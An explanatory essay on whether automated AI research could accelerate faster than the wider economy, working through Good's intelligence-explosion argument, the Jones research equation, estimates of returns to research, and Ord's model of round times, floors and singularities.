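# Will AI Research Accelerate Faster Than the Wider Economy? Comparing Their Feedback Loops

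## The question, and the terms needed to compare feedback loops

A feedback loop is a process whose output later becomes an input to the same process. Most technologies are part of one. Better farming, for example, feeds more people, some of whom go on to improve farming. Artificial intelligence has a much shorter loop, because building an AI system is largely intellectual work and AI systems do intellectual work, so a good one can help build its successor. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives small examples from the past decade in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022. By 2026, AI systems were helping to write the code of new AI systems.

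Some people who study this expect the short feedback loop inside AI research to make AI improve faster each year, while farms, factories and hospitals change at about their usual pace. Others answer that the economy is full of feedback loops and that hardly any of them have produced growth that kept accelerating.

### Good's argument and the AI Impacts objection

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave an early argument that AI would run away. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

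He had given a rougher version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There he proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", by which he meant far faster than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Both dates passed without such a machine, which counts against Good's timing but doesn't affect his logic.

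The logic also has a gap. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better than itself, the next machine manages a gain of 5 percent, the one after that 2.5 percent, and so on, each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, yet none is ever as much as 22 percent better than the first. Gains shrink in this way wherever researchers find the easy improvements early and have only hard ones left. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Good by name on this point, arguing that diminishing returns can prevent the explosion, and so can a bottleneck, an input that the loop needs and that nothing else can replace.

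AI Impacts, a research project that gathers historical evidence on how technologies develop, came at the matter from another side. Katja Grace, who ran it, found the long debate over whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world disappointing, because it had changed so few minds. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) she proposed a written summary of the evidence as a first step, and began by collecting the reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI progress. The collection itself is AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which the project last updated in May 2020. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board.)

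Its account of the intelligence explosion is fair to Good. Human brains are the main source of intelligence, and people do not improve them much. Artificial intelligence would let the most intelligent entities work on their own intelligence, so that each step made the next one easier and therefore faster. The objection is that self-reinforcing loops turn up everywhere and rarely have the speed and the reach to become the main force at work. Anyone who expects the AI loop to be an exception owes a reason beyond the bare fact that a loop exists. AI Impacts knew of no such reason, allowed that contenders probably existed, and named two things that would make the argument strong:

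- a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop;
- quantitative models of how the variables in the loop currently relate to one another, if those models pointed to very fast growth.

This is hard to fault as an argument about the burden of proof, but the word "rarely" has less support than it seems to. AI Impacts counted discontinuities, meaning single advances worth many years of earlier progress, and verified about five that were worth more than ten years. It did not give a similar count of feedback loops. It also pointed out that a loop in which each step is only a little faster than the last is not strictly a discontinuity, however abrupt it might look to the people living through it. The count of discontinuities therefore gives the objection little support, and the objection rests on a general impression of how feedback loops behave. That impression is probably right,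 but it doesn't help us decide which features of a loop would make it an exception.

A feedback loop might run faster when each improvement leads more directly to the next. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a podcast interview, Filan (2021) compared machine learning with breadmaking. When people get better at making bread, everyone grows up a little healthier or the population gets a little bigger, so more people might find a better way to make bread. Machine learning seems much closer to the thing that improves it, though Filan admitted that the argument sounded weaker out loud than it had in his head. Grace agreed that tighter loops probably go faster, other things equal. But she said that tight loops already exist, since people write software that immediately helps them write better software, and that the result so far had not been terrifying. In her view, the world was already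 in a slow-moving intelligence explosion, with this kind of feedback throughout the economy. She could imagine a quantitative model in which the new loop made everything much faster, but she had not yet seen one.

Several such models now exist, and they reach different conclusions, partly because they describe different situations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a future in which AI does all AI research, and finds it plausible that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues start from how much AI had helped its developers up to September 2026. They roughly estimate that the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate on its own but is getting stronger.

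### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

"Running away" is too vague to test. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, exponentially if it gains the same percentage, and super-exponentially if the percentage gain rises from one period to the next. The three quantities below all start at 100, with each year's percentage gain in brackets.

| Year | Linear (adds 100 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Super-exponential (multiplies by 2, then 3, 4 and 5) |
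|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 (+100%) | 200 (+100%) | 200 (+100%) |
| 2 | 300 (+50%) | 400 (+100%) | 600 (+200%) |
| 3 | 400 (+33%) | 800 (+100%) | 2,400 (+300%) |
| 4 | 500 (+25%) | 1,600 (+100%) | 12,000 (+400%) |

The columns are indistinguishable after one year, but after four the largest number is 24 times the smallest. Short records of real progress fit all three patterns, as the first two rows do, so they can't show which pattern progress is following.

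Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, also shows the difference between these kinds of growth. The linear quantity takes one year to double the first time, two years the second time and four years the third. The exponential quantity always takes one year. The super-exponential quantity's doubling time falls from twelve months in the first year to about seven and a half in the second, six in the third and a little over five in the fourth. A short doubling time alone is not evidence of acceleration. A quantity that keeps doubling every month is growing exponentially, at a fast but constant rate, whereas an economy whose growth gradually rises from 2 to 3 percent a year is accelerating.

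Some super-exponential curves rise faster than the one in the table. Ord describes a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose AI systems took over the work of doubling them. Each doubling would then also double the speed of the AI researchers, and so halve the wait for the next one. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. The waits would add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

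Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which in these models means only that a curve goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. As physicists often do, he treats it as a sign that the model omits some limit that must take effect before that date. The super-exponential column in the table has no singularity, because its value is finite in every year, however far the table is extended. Ord argues that real AI research would more likely follow curves of this kind, because a full round of the loop cannot become arbitrarily short.

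Most of the models compress the patterns into one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is how much it gains per unit of time, k is a constant, and p sets how strongly the present level affects the gains. Each time A doubles, dA/dt is multiplied by 2^p. (Ord calls this exponent r, but much of the economic work on AI uses r for something else.)

- With p = 0 the gains never change, and growth is linear.
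- With p = ½ the gains go up by 41 percent when A doubles. That is less than A itself has gone up, so the percentage growth rate falls by 29 percent. Growth is faster than linear and slower than exponential.
- With p = 1 gains and level rise together, and growth is exponential.
- With p = 2 the gains quadruple and the percentage growth rate doubles. This is Solomonoff's case.

In this equation, any p above 1 leads to a singularity, and economists call p = 1 a knife-edge. Good's argument works only if p exceeds 1, but he only gave a reason to think p is positive, which is a much weaker claim.

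### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and elasticity

To apply the equation to AI, modellers have to define A. Intelligence is hard to measure, so they mostly use something they can count. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and test ideas. Forethought describes two ways developers make better models. They can use more compute and data, as with GPT-3, which was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. Or they can find better software, which includes the model's design, the training method, the selection of data and the tools around the finished system.

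Algorithmic efficiency measures software progress by how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If it doubles, the developer needs half as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700. That is about nine and a half doublings of algorithmic efficiency, or one roughly every nine months.

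Algorithms have improved quickly in some fields and barely at all in others. According to estimates that Forethought collected, the training efficiency of image recognition doubled about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, and that of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Outside AI, close to half of the classes of algorithm in one broad survey had seen essentially no improvement over several decades, at least on problems with very large datasets.

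Efficiency doesn't measure all progress in AI. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, for conversation and giving it a simple interface, and there is no obvious way to express the value of those changes as a number of efficiency doublings. A developer can also use an efficiency gain either to reproduce last year's model at lower cost or to build a more capable model at last year's cost.

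The models use elasticities to measure how strongly one thing in the loop affects the next. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 percent more of some input brings half a percent more output, the elasticity is 0.5. The p in the growth equation is also an elasticity, the percentage by which the gains rise when A rises by 1 percent.

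Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency makes a model 0.5 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability brings 0.6 percent more algorithmic improvements. Then 1 percent more efficiency leads to 0.3 percent more algorithmic improvements. Cunningham and colleagues define a loop's strength as this product, and they add the strengths when several loops run at once.

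These terms clarify Filan's bread example. A long loop can lose strength at every step. Two steps with an elasticity of 0.8 pass on 64 percent of an improvement, and five such steps pass on 33 percent. But a step with an elasticity above 1 adds strength, so a long loop is not necessarily weak. Long loops also usually take more time, which is a separate disadvantage.

### The loops, and what "accelerate faster" can mean

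The laboratory loop is the modern form of what Good described. Better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Economy-wide loops are longer and run through people, industries and money.

- **Population:** better technology supports more people, and more people produce more ideas.
- **Adoption:** a technology spreads to new users and industries, whose data, experience and inventions then improve it.
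- **Investment:** better technology raises output or revenue, which pays for more research and more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues include the investment loop in their theory but leave it out of their empirical work, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. That is a reasonable guess, but they assume it in their calculation rather than test it.

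Whether the laboratory loop will "accelerate faster" than the others runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep the growth rate rising even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, do not grow. If a company triples its chips every year and its models improve faster and faster, the chips may explain all of the acceleration. Whether a loop passes this test depends on the returns to research, meaning how much extra technology a doubling of research effort produces. Grace distinguished between a loop that strengthens gradually, with some warning, and one that appears at full strength. The growth rate can rise in either case.

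How fast a feedback loop improves technology depends partly on how long each round takes. Suppose two loops each add 10 percent per round, but one takes a month per round and the other takes 25 years. After a year, the monthly loop has more than tripled its technology, while the other is still in its first round. Neither is accelerating, since both add a constant percentage per round, but in practical terms the monthly loop is far ahead.

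*How far can the process go?* Good allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. An associate editor of the book containing his essay added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little headway for a long time. Ceilings are easiest to see in narrow tasks. Cunningham and colleagues observe that if the low-level code that carries out a model's calculations already gets 50 percent of what the hardware could deliver, nobody can improve it by more than a factor of two. A feedback loop driven mostly by such improvements speeds up progress briefly and then stalls. A laboratory might also depend on things that only the outside world can supply, and much of the 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was about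 this possibility.

How long each round of a feedback loop takes does not determine whether growth accelerates or how far it goes. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 studied population and technology over the last million years. Each round of the loop between them took something like a human generation, which is much slower than a software team works. Yet the growth rate rose substantially, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive, and the process continued up to the modern world. A laboratory loop could have rounds a thousand times shorter and still run out of improvements within a year.

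## How returns to research decide whether a loop speeds up

Every improvement in AI adds to the labour available for research, because better AI systems can do more of the work. It also uses up an idea, and since researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, the next improvement takes more labour. The loop accelerates if the supply of labour grows faster than the labour each new improvement requires. To compare the two, most people who model AI doing AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for whole economies with human researchers.

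### The Jones equation

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

As before, A is the technology's level and dA/dt is its gains. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The argument is about the two exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta).

λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as many improvements. In practice some of them duplicate each other's work and all of them spend more time coordinating, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make only 52 percent more improvements.

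β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves, or the fishing-out effect. It is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the gain into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate halves every time the technology doubles. Growth also keeps slowing for any other β above zero unless the number of researchers increases. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by noting that better technology had also let the population grow exponentially, which kept adding researchers.

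The growth rate stays constant if L^λ rises in proportion to A^β. Each doubling of the technology therefore requires 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers. Returns to research, r, equal λ/β, so this factor is 2^(1/r). If r = ½, steady growth requires four times as many researchers for each doubling. If r = 2, it requires 41 percent more researchers.

r is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count 200 people working for a year as twice the input of 100 people working for a year, because today's technology depends on all the work that went into it.

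### When AI does all the research

Suppose now that AI systems do all the work of improving AI, and that A is algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then the compute available, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With the stock of chips fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, which leaves the growth equation from the previous section, dA/dt = k × A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1.

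Following a single doubling of A gives the same result. When A doubles, research labour doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" and "fizzle" for speeding up and slowing down.

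Much depends on the step L = C × A, which requires that people no longer do any part of the research. It also counts only the number of AI researchers, not improvements in their intelligence. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also spend research effort on making AI more intelligent.

The step is exact if A measures how cheaply a developer can run an AI system. Most of the data concern how cheaply developers can train one, and cheaper training gives them a more capable system rather than more copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through both cases in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* For training, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

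### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use the model to ask how soon AI progress could be ten times as fast as it is now. For both exponents, they average the central estimates for three areas of AI research from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.39), or 76 percent, as long as the previous one, and the growth rate rises by 31 percent with each doubling. A tenfold increase in the growth rate therefore takes log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.

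Converting doublings into months requires a length for the first one. Recent estimates suggest that better software alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the first doubling is assumed to take that long. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. At that point AI would progress as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace.

The table compares this case with r = 1 and r = 0.72, the second of which comes from swapping the two exponents. Each cell shows how many months a doubling takes, with the months since the start in brackets.

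| Doubling | Efficiency reached | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 (4.5) | 4.5 (4.5) | 4.5 (4.5) |
| 2 | 4 times | 3.4 (7.9) | 4.5 (9.0) | 5.9 (10.4) |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.6 (10.6) | 4.5 (13.5) | 7.7 (18.1) |
| 5 | 32 times | 1.5 (14.1) | 4.5 (22.5) | 13.3 (41.5) |
| 7 | 128 times | 0.9 (16.1) | 4.5 (31.5) | 22.8 (81.7) |
| 9 | 512 times | 0.5 (17.3) | 4.5 (40.5) | 39.1 (150.7) |

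After two doublings, the accelerating case is only two and a half months ahead of the fading one, but after nine it is more than eleven years ahead. The doubling times in the r = 1.39 column never add up to more than 19 months, so the curve reaches a singularity at month 19 and the model has to fail by then. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up comes about two months earlier.

The value of λ is a bigger problem. With λ = 1.40, twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many improvements, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to data too sparse to estimate λ and β separately. They hope that the ratio r is still about right. That is reasonable, and r is enough to determine whether progress accelerates. But how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β, and the same r is compatible with many differences.

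If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 0.6, a value that other modellers use, then β is 0.43 and λ − β is 0.17. The growth rate then takes almost 20 doublings of efficiency, or about 37 months, to rise tenfold. Efficiency has to improve nearly a millionfold in that time, compared with a few hundredfold under Chan and colleagues' numbers. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 took seven years. Someone can therefore accept r = 1.39, and that progress would accelerate, without accepting that it would be ten times faster within a year and a half.

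### Estimates of r in ordinary industries

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the percentage rate at which a technology improved by the rate at which research effort grew, over a period when both rates were steady.

Such comparisons tend to be discouraging outside computing. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined a range of industries, products and firms and found research effort rising substantially almost everywhere while research productivity fell sharply. Its figures for the US economy as a whole imply an r of about 0.32, which means that research effort has to rise almost ninefold for the economy's productivity to double. Epoch AI repeated the calculation and got 0.25, which means that research effort has to rise sixteenfold.

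The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet the returns to research were high. Research effort doubled a little over four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, so r, the number of density doublings per doubling of effort, is roughly 5. Davidson and colleagues report about the same figure for chip technology, measured by the computation that a dollar buys. So r can be far above 1 even in a field where ideas have become much harder to find.

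Chip progress did not keep accelerating, despite an r of 5, because better chips did not supply more chip designers. Companies had to hire the designers and chose how fast to add them. A high r produces acceleration only if the technology supplies its own research labour, and so far only AI research looks likely to do so.

### Estimates of r in software and AI

Among fields with their own research records, software is the closest to AI research, and its best record comes from Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine. Volunteers propose changes to the code and the project tests each one by playing games, so Epoch AI used the number of tests to measure research input. It measured output by converting the gain in playing strength from each update into the extra computing time that would have given the same gain. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just over one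 standard error below the threshold of 1, so the chess data are weak evidence that the loop would fizzle rather than speed up.

| Field | Estimated r | What the researchers counted as research effort |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Research effort across the economy |
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | Authors publishing in the field |
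| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 | Authors publishing in the field |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 3.5 | Authors publishing in the field |
| Chip technology | about 5 | All inputs to hardware research |

The software estimates for fields other than chess are weak. For each of these fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years, so it fitted the model to a single data point and could not check the fit. None of these estimates was above 1 by a statistically significant margin, and Epoch AI gave more weight to the chess estimate than to any of them.

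Ho and Whitfill extended this work to language models. They counted papers published on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language, and compared the growth in papers with estimates of software progress in each field. Their central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 percent range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1, while the ranges for vision and reinforcement learning both included 1, and one went as low as 0.38.

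Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using one company's compute spending and staff to measure research input. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it took up about two-thirds of the research budget. Over the same period, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Research input therefore grew slightly faster than efficiency, which makes r about 0.96. This estimate is below 1, while their other method put r above 1 for the same technology.

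Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts with the estimate for image recognition and adjusts it to describe a laboratory that has a fixed stock of chips and where AI does all the research.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools improve AI after training | 4 |
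| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers stop getting larger hardware, for which they could find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought's final estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and it puts the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 percent. Davidson and colleagues had put it at about 50 percent a few months earlier. Each adjustment is reasonable, but its size is largely a matter of judgment. For example, the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 and changing nothing else gives a final r of almost exactly 1. The estimate is best read as near the threshold and highly uncertain.

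The two groups' figures also measure different things, because Forethought has already reduced its r to allow for fixed compute and Ho and Whitfill have not. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a simple allowance of this kind would cut their estimates to a third, which puts every central estimate below 1. It is still unclear how large the allowance should be. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from data on four AI laboratories, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

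### Missing inputs and changing conditions

More and better data would narrow these ranges, but it is also hard to decide which research to count, because ideas move between fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which came largely from work in computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. Similarly, staff numbers at OpenAI leave out the academic research that OpenAI used.

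Leaving some research effort out of the estimate can make r too high or too low, depending on whether the missing effort grew faster or slower than the effort counted. Ho and Whitfill argue that academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly than those of AI companies, so including academia would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise r. If total effort had grown 2.2-fold a year instead of about 3.2-fold, the estimate of r for OpenAI would rise from 0.96 to about 1.4. But academic ideas might not work at the scale of the largest models, in which case leaving academia out would matter little.

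Growth in compute biases the estimates in the other direction. All the AI estimates come from years in which developers were also buying far more chips, and some software improvements bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of compute. Chan and colleagues give the Transformer as an example. Some of the measured returns to research may therefore be returns to buying chips. In a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical figures suggest. This is probably the most serious of the known biases.

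Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not apply after automation. Economists have tested the Jones equation on research efforts that grew by a few percent a year, but AI could multiply research labour by thousands in a short time. The equation has no limit on how much work can go on in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the present level of software limits how much extra labour can achieve at once. His model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

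Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. If many mediocre researchers can't replace one excellent researcher, gains in capability are worth more than the model allows, and the true r is higher. But if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown more slowly in the past, and r would be lower. Nobody has good data on how much research a smarter AI system does compared with many copies of a less capable one.

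r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software has limits. Forethought guesses that when AI takes over AI research, software will still have between 6 and 16 factors of ten left to gain. In its model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. With eleven factors of ten to go, or about 37 doublings, that takes six doublings. By then the growth rate has risen by only about 14 percent, and progress slows from there. In Forethought's middle case, almost all of the speed-up comes from a jump at the start, when a huge number of AI researchers begin work at once, rather than from r being above 1.

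### A fast loop can still fade

r divides doublings of technology by doublings of effort, so it has no unit of time in it. The pace comes from other parts of the equation, such as δ and the number of chips. In Chan and colleagues' example, the 17 months come from the assumption that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If it took eight months, the average for language models up to 2023, the tenfold speed-up would arrive after about 30 months with exactly the same r.

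A slow loop can accelerate, as the feedback loop between population and technology did. According to Davidson and colleagues, the human population took about 1,100 years to double from the year 0, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

A loop can also start fast and then slow down. In Forethought's scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast as a person. The middle estimate is that this makes software progress eight times faster. If software efficiency had been doubling every three months, it would now double in 11 days. Suppose that r is only 0.6 and that λ is 0.3, Forethought's middle value after allowing for fixed compute. Then β is 0.5, and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before. After 15 doublings, about 18 months later, the doubling time is back to three months. By then, software is some 33,000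 times as efficient as it was at the start, compared with about 60 times if the old pace had continued.

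## How the time for one round of the loop sets its pace

A technology that improves by 20 percent per round becomes about 1,470 times better in ten years if each round takes three months (1.2^40 ≈ 1,470 over 40 rounds). If a round takes ten years, it becomes 1.2 times better in that time. Returns to research, r, can be the same in both cases. The Jones equation has no term for the length of a round, and in it each improvement raises research effort immediately.

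An AI laboratory has to find a better algorithm, test it and train a new model with it before that model can start looking for the next improvement. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop its generation time, a term scientists also use for population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In a human population, it is roughly the average age at which parents have children. Recent models of AI research mostly leave generation time out, but Ord argues that it strongly influences which kinds of growth are possible.

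### From a smooth curve to a staircase

When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder on each trip between them. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. A smooth curve describes steps that short well enough, but it can be badly wrong for AI research, where the steps can last months or years.

Ord therefore counts rounds:

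A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

A_n is the level of the technology after n rounds, and f(A_n) is the gain from the next one. He then puts the rounds on a calendar. If round n takes a time T_n, it ends at the date

t_n = T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n

and the technology stays at A_n until the following round ends. Ord calls this pair of equations a time-embedded difference equation. On a graph it looks like a staircase whose steps can differ in both height and width.

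Suppose the technology starts at 1, each round takes one month, and the gain in each round equals the square of the current level (p = 2 in the growth equation). The smooth equation reaches infinity after one month. The staircase has reached 2 by then, and in the following months it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows much faster than exponentially, but its value is finite on every date.

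A different f would not change that. If every round takes the same time, only a finite number fit between today and any later date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The same holds if rounds vary in length but never get shorter than some minimum.

In the growth equation, super-exponential growth always leads to a singularity. Some other smooth equations allow it without one, for instance when gains are proportional to A × log(A), but Ord shows that these are narrow exceptions. When growth happens in rounds of fixed length, super-exponential growth never leads to a singularity.

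This makes measurements easy to misread. In the example above, the doubling time falls from a month in the first round to less than three days in the fifth. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might conclude that a singularity was close, although every round still takes a month. Ord also imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If this pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold, but the trend would still not lead to a singularity.

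### When a singularity is still possible

A singularity requires the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord proves that the technology goes to infinity at a finite date if both of these conditions hold, and only then:

- The round times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … have a finite sum, even over infinitely many rounds.
- The gains from the rounds have an infinite sum.

If the round times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, so their gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite sum, the technology never rises above a finite level, however many rounds there are. If the round times have a finite sum and the gains don't, infinitely many rounds end before a single date, and their gains take the technology past every finite level.

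The condition on round times is stricter than it looks. In the table, the first round always takes 12 months.

| How round times change | First five rounds, in months | Time for infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| They stay the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Infinite |
| Round n takes 1/n as long as the first | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 | Infinite |
| Round n takes 1/n² as long as the first | 12, 3, 1.3, 0.75, 0.48 | 19.7 months |
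| Each takes half as long as the one before | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 24 months |

In the second row, rounds keep getting shorter and approach zero length, but they shrink too slowly to keep the total time finite. The first 12,367 rounds take ten years. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec found the same dividing line around 2000 in models where each generation of computers designs the next. A singularity followed if generation n was n² times as fast as the first, but not if it was only n times as fast. Solomonoff's model corresponds to the last row.

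Even a loop with very fast gains has no singularity if its round times shrink too slowly. Ord gives an example in which each round multiplies A by 2^A and round n takes 1/n as long as the first. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a month, A has 620 digits after little more than two months. In his opposite example, round n adds only 1/n to A, but the round times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. This loop reaches a singularity about 101 months after the start, although A has grown by only about 225 by month 90.

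The theorem therefore describes how a loop ends, but it can be a poor guide to the next ten years. Ord also warns that AI progress can be dangerous without a singularity, or even a change in the shape of its curve. If AI made research ten times as fast and then gave no further speedup, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Four phases and a floor

Ord doubts that rounds can shrink to nothing. The loops that improve AI vary widely in length. Replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same. This is plausible,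 but it is his judgment rather than a measurement.

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases, numbered zero to three, if each round improves the technology by a constant percentage and cannot take less than some minimum time.

- In phase 0, people do all the research and growth is exponential.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the research and rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
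- In phase 2, rounds have reached their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- In phase 3, the technology approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each round improves AI by 20 percent. The first round takes a year, and each later one is 10 percent shorter until rounds reach a floor of three months. Reaching the floor takes 14 rounds, or about 7.7 years. By then AI is about 13 times as good as at the start, and its annual growth has risen from 20 percent to 107 percent. Without the floor, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years, and AI would improve without limit in that time. With the floor, AI after ten years is about 66 times as good as at the start, and it keeps growing by 107 percent a year until it nears the ceiling.

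The constant percentage matters. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth at the floor would be linear.

Ord warns against assuming that only the limits of intelligence could set the ceiling in phase 3. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. Progress could stall long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence, because silicon chips or neural networks can't be improved further, because the training data lack information about some skill, or because the AI system that began the process has some limitation. Different intelligence explosions could also stop at different levels.

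### Delays that slow the loop and delays that limit it

A delay that lengthens every step by the same proportion can slow acceleration without ending it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) applies this argument to delays caused by a shortage of good training data. Suppose the steps from one AI generation to the next would take 8 months, then 6, then 4.5, each three-quarters as long as the one before. If every step takes 50 percent longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. Each is still three-quarters as long as the previous one, and if the pattern continues indefinitely, the total time for all steps rises from 32 months to 48.

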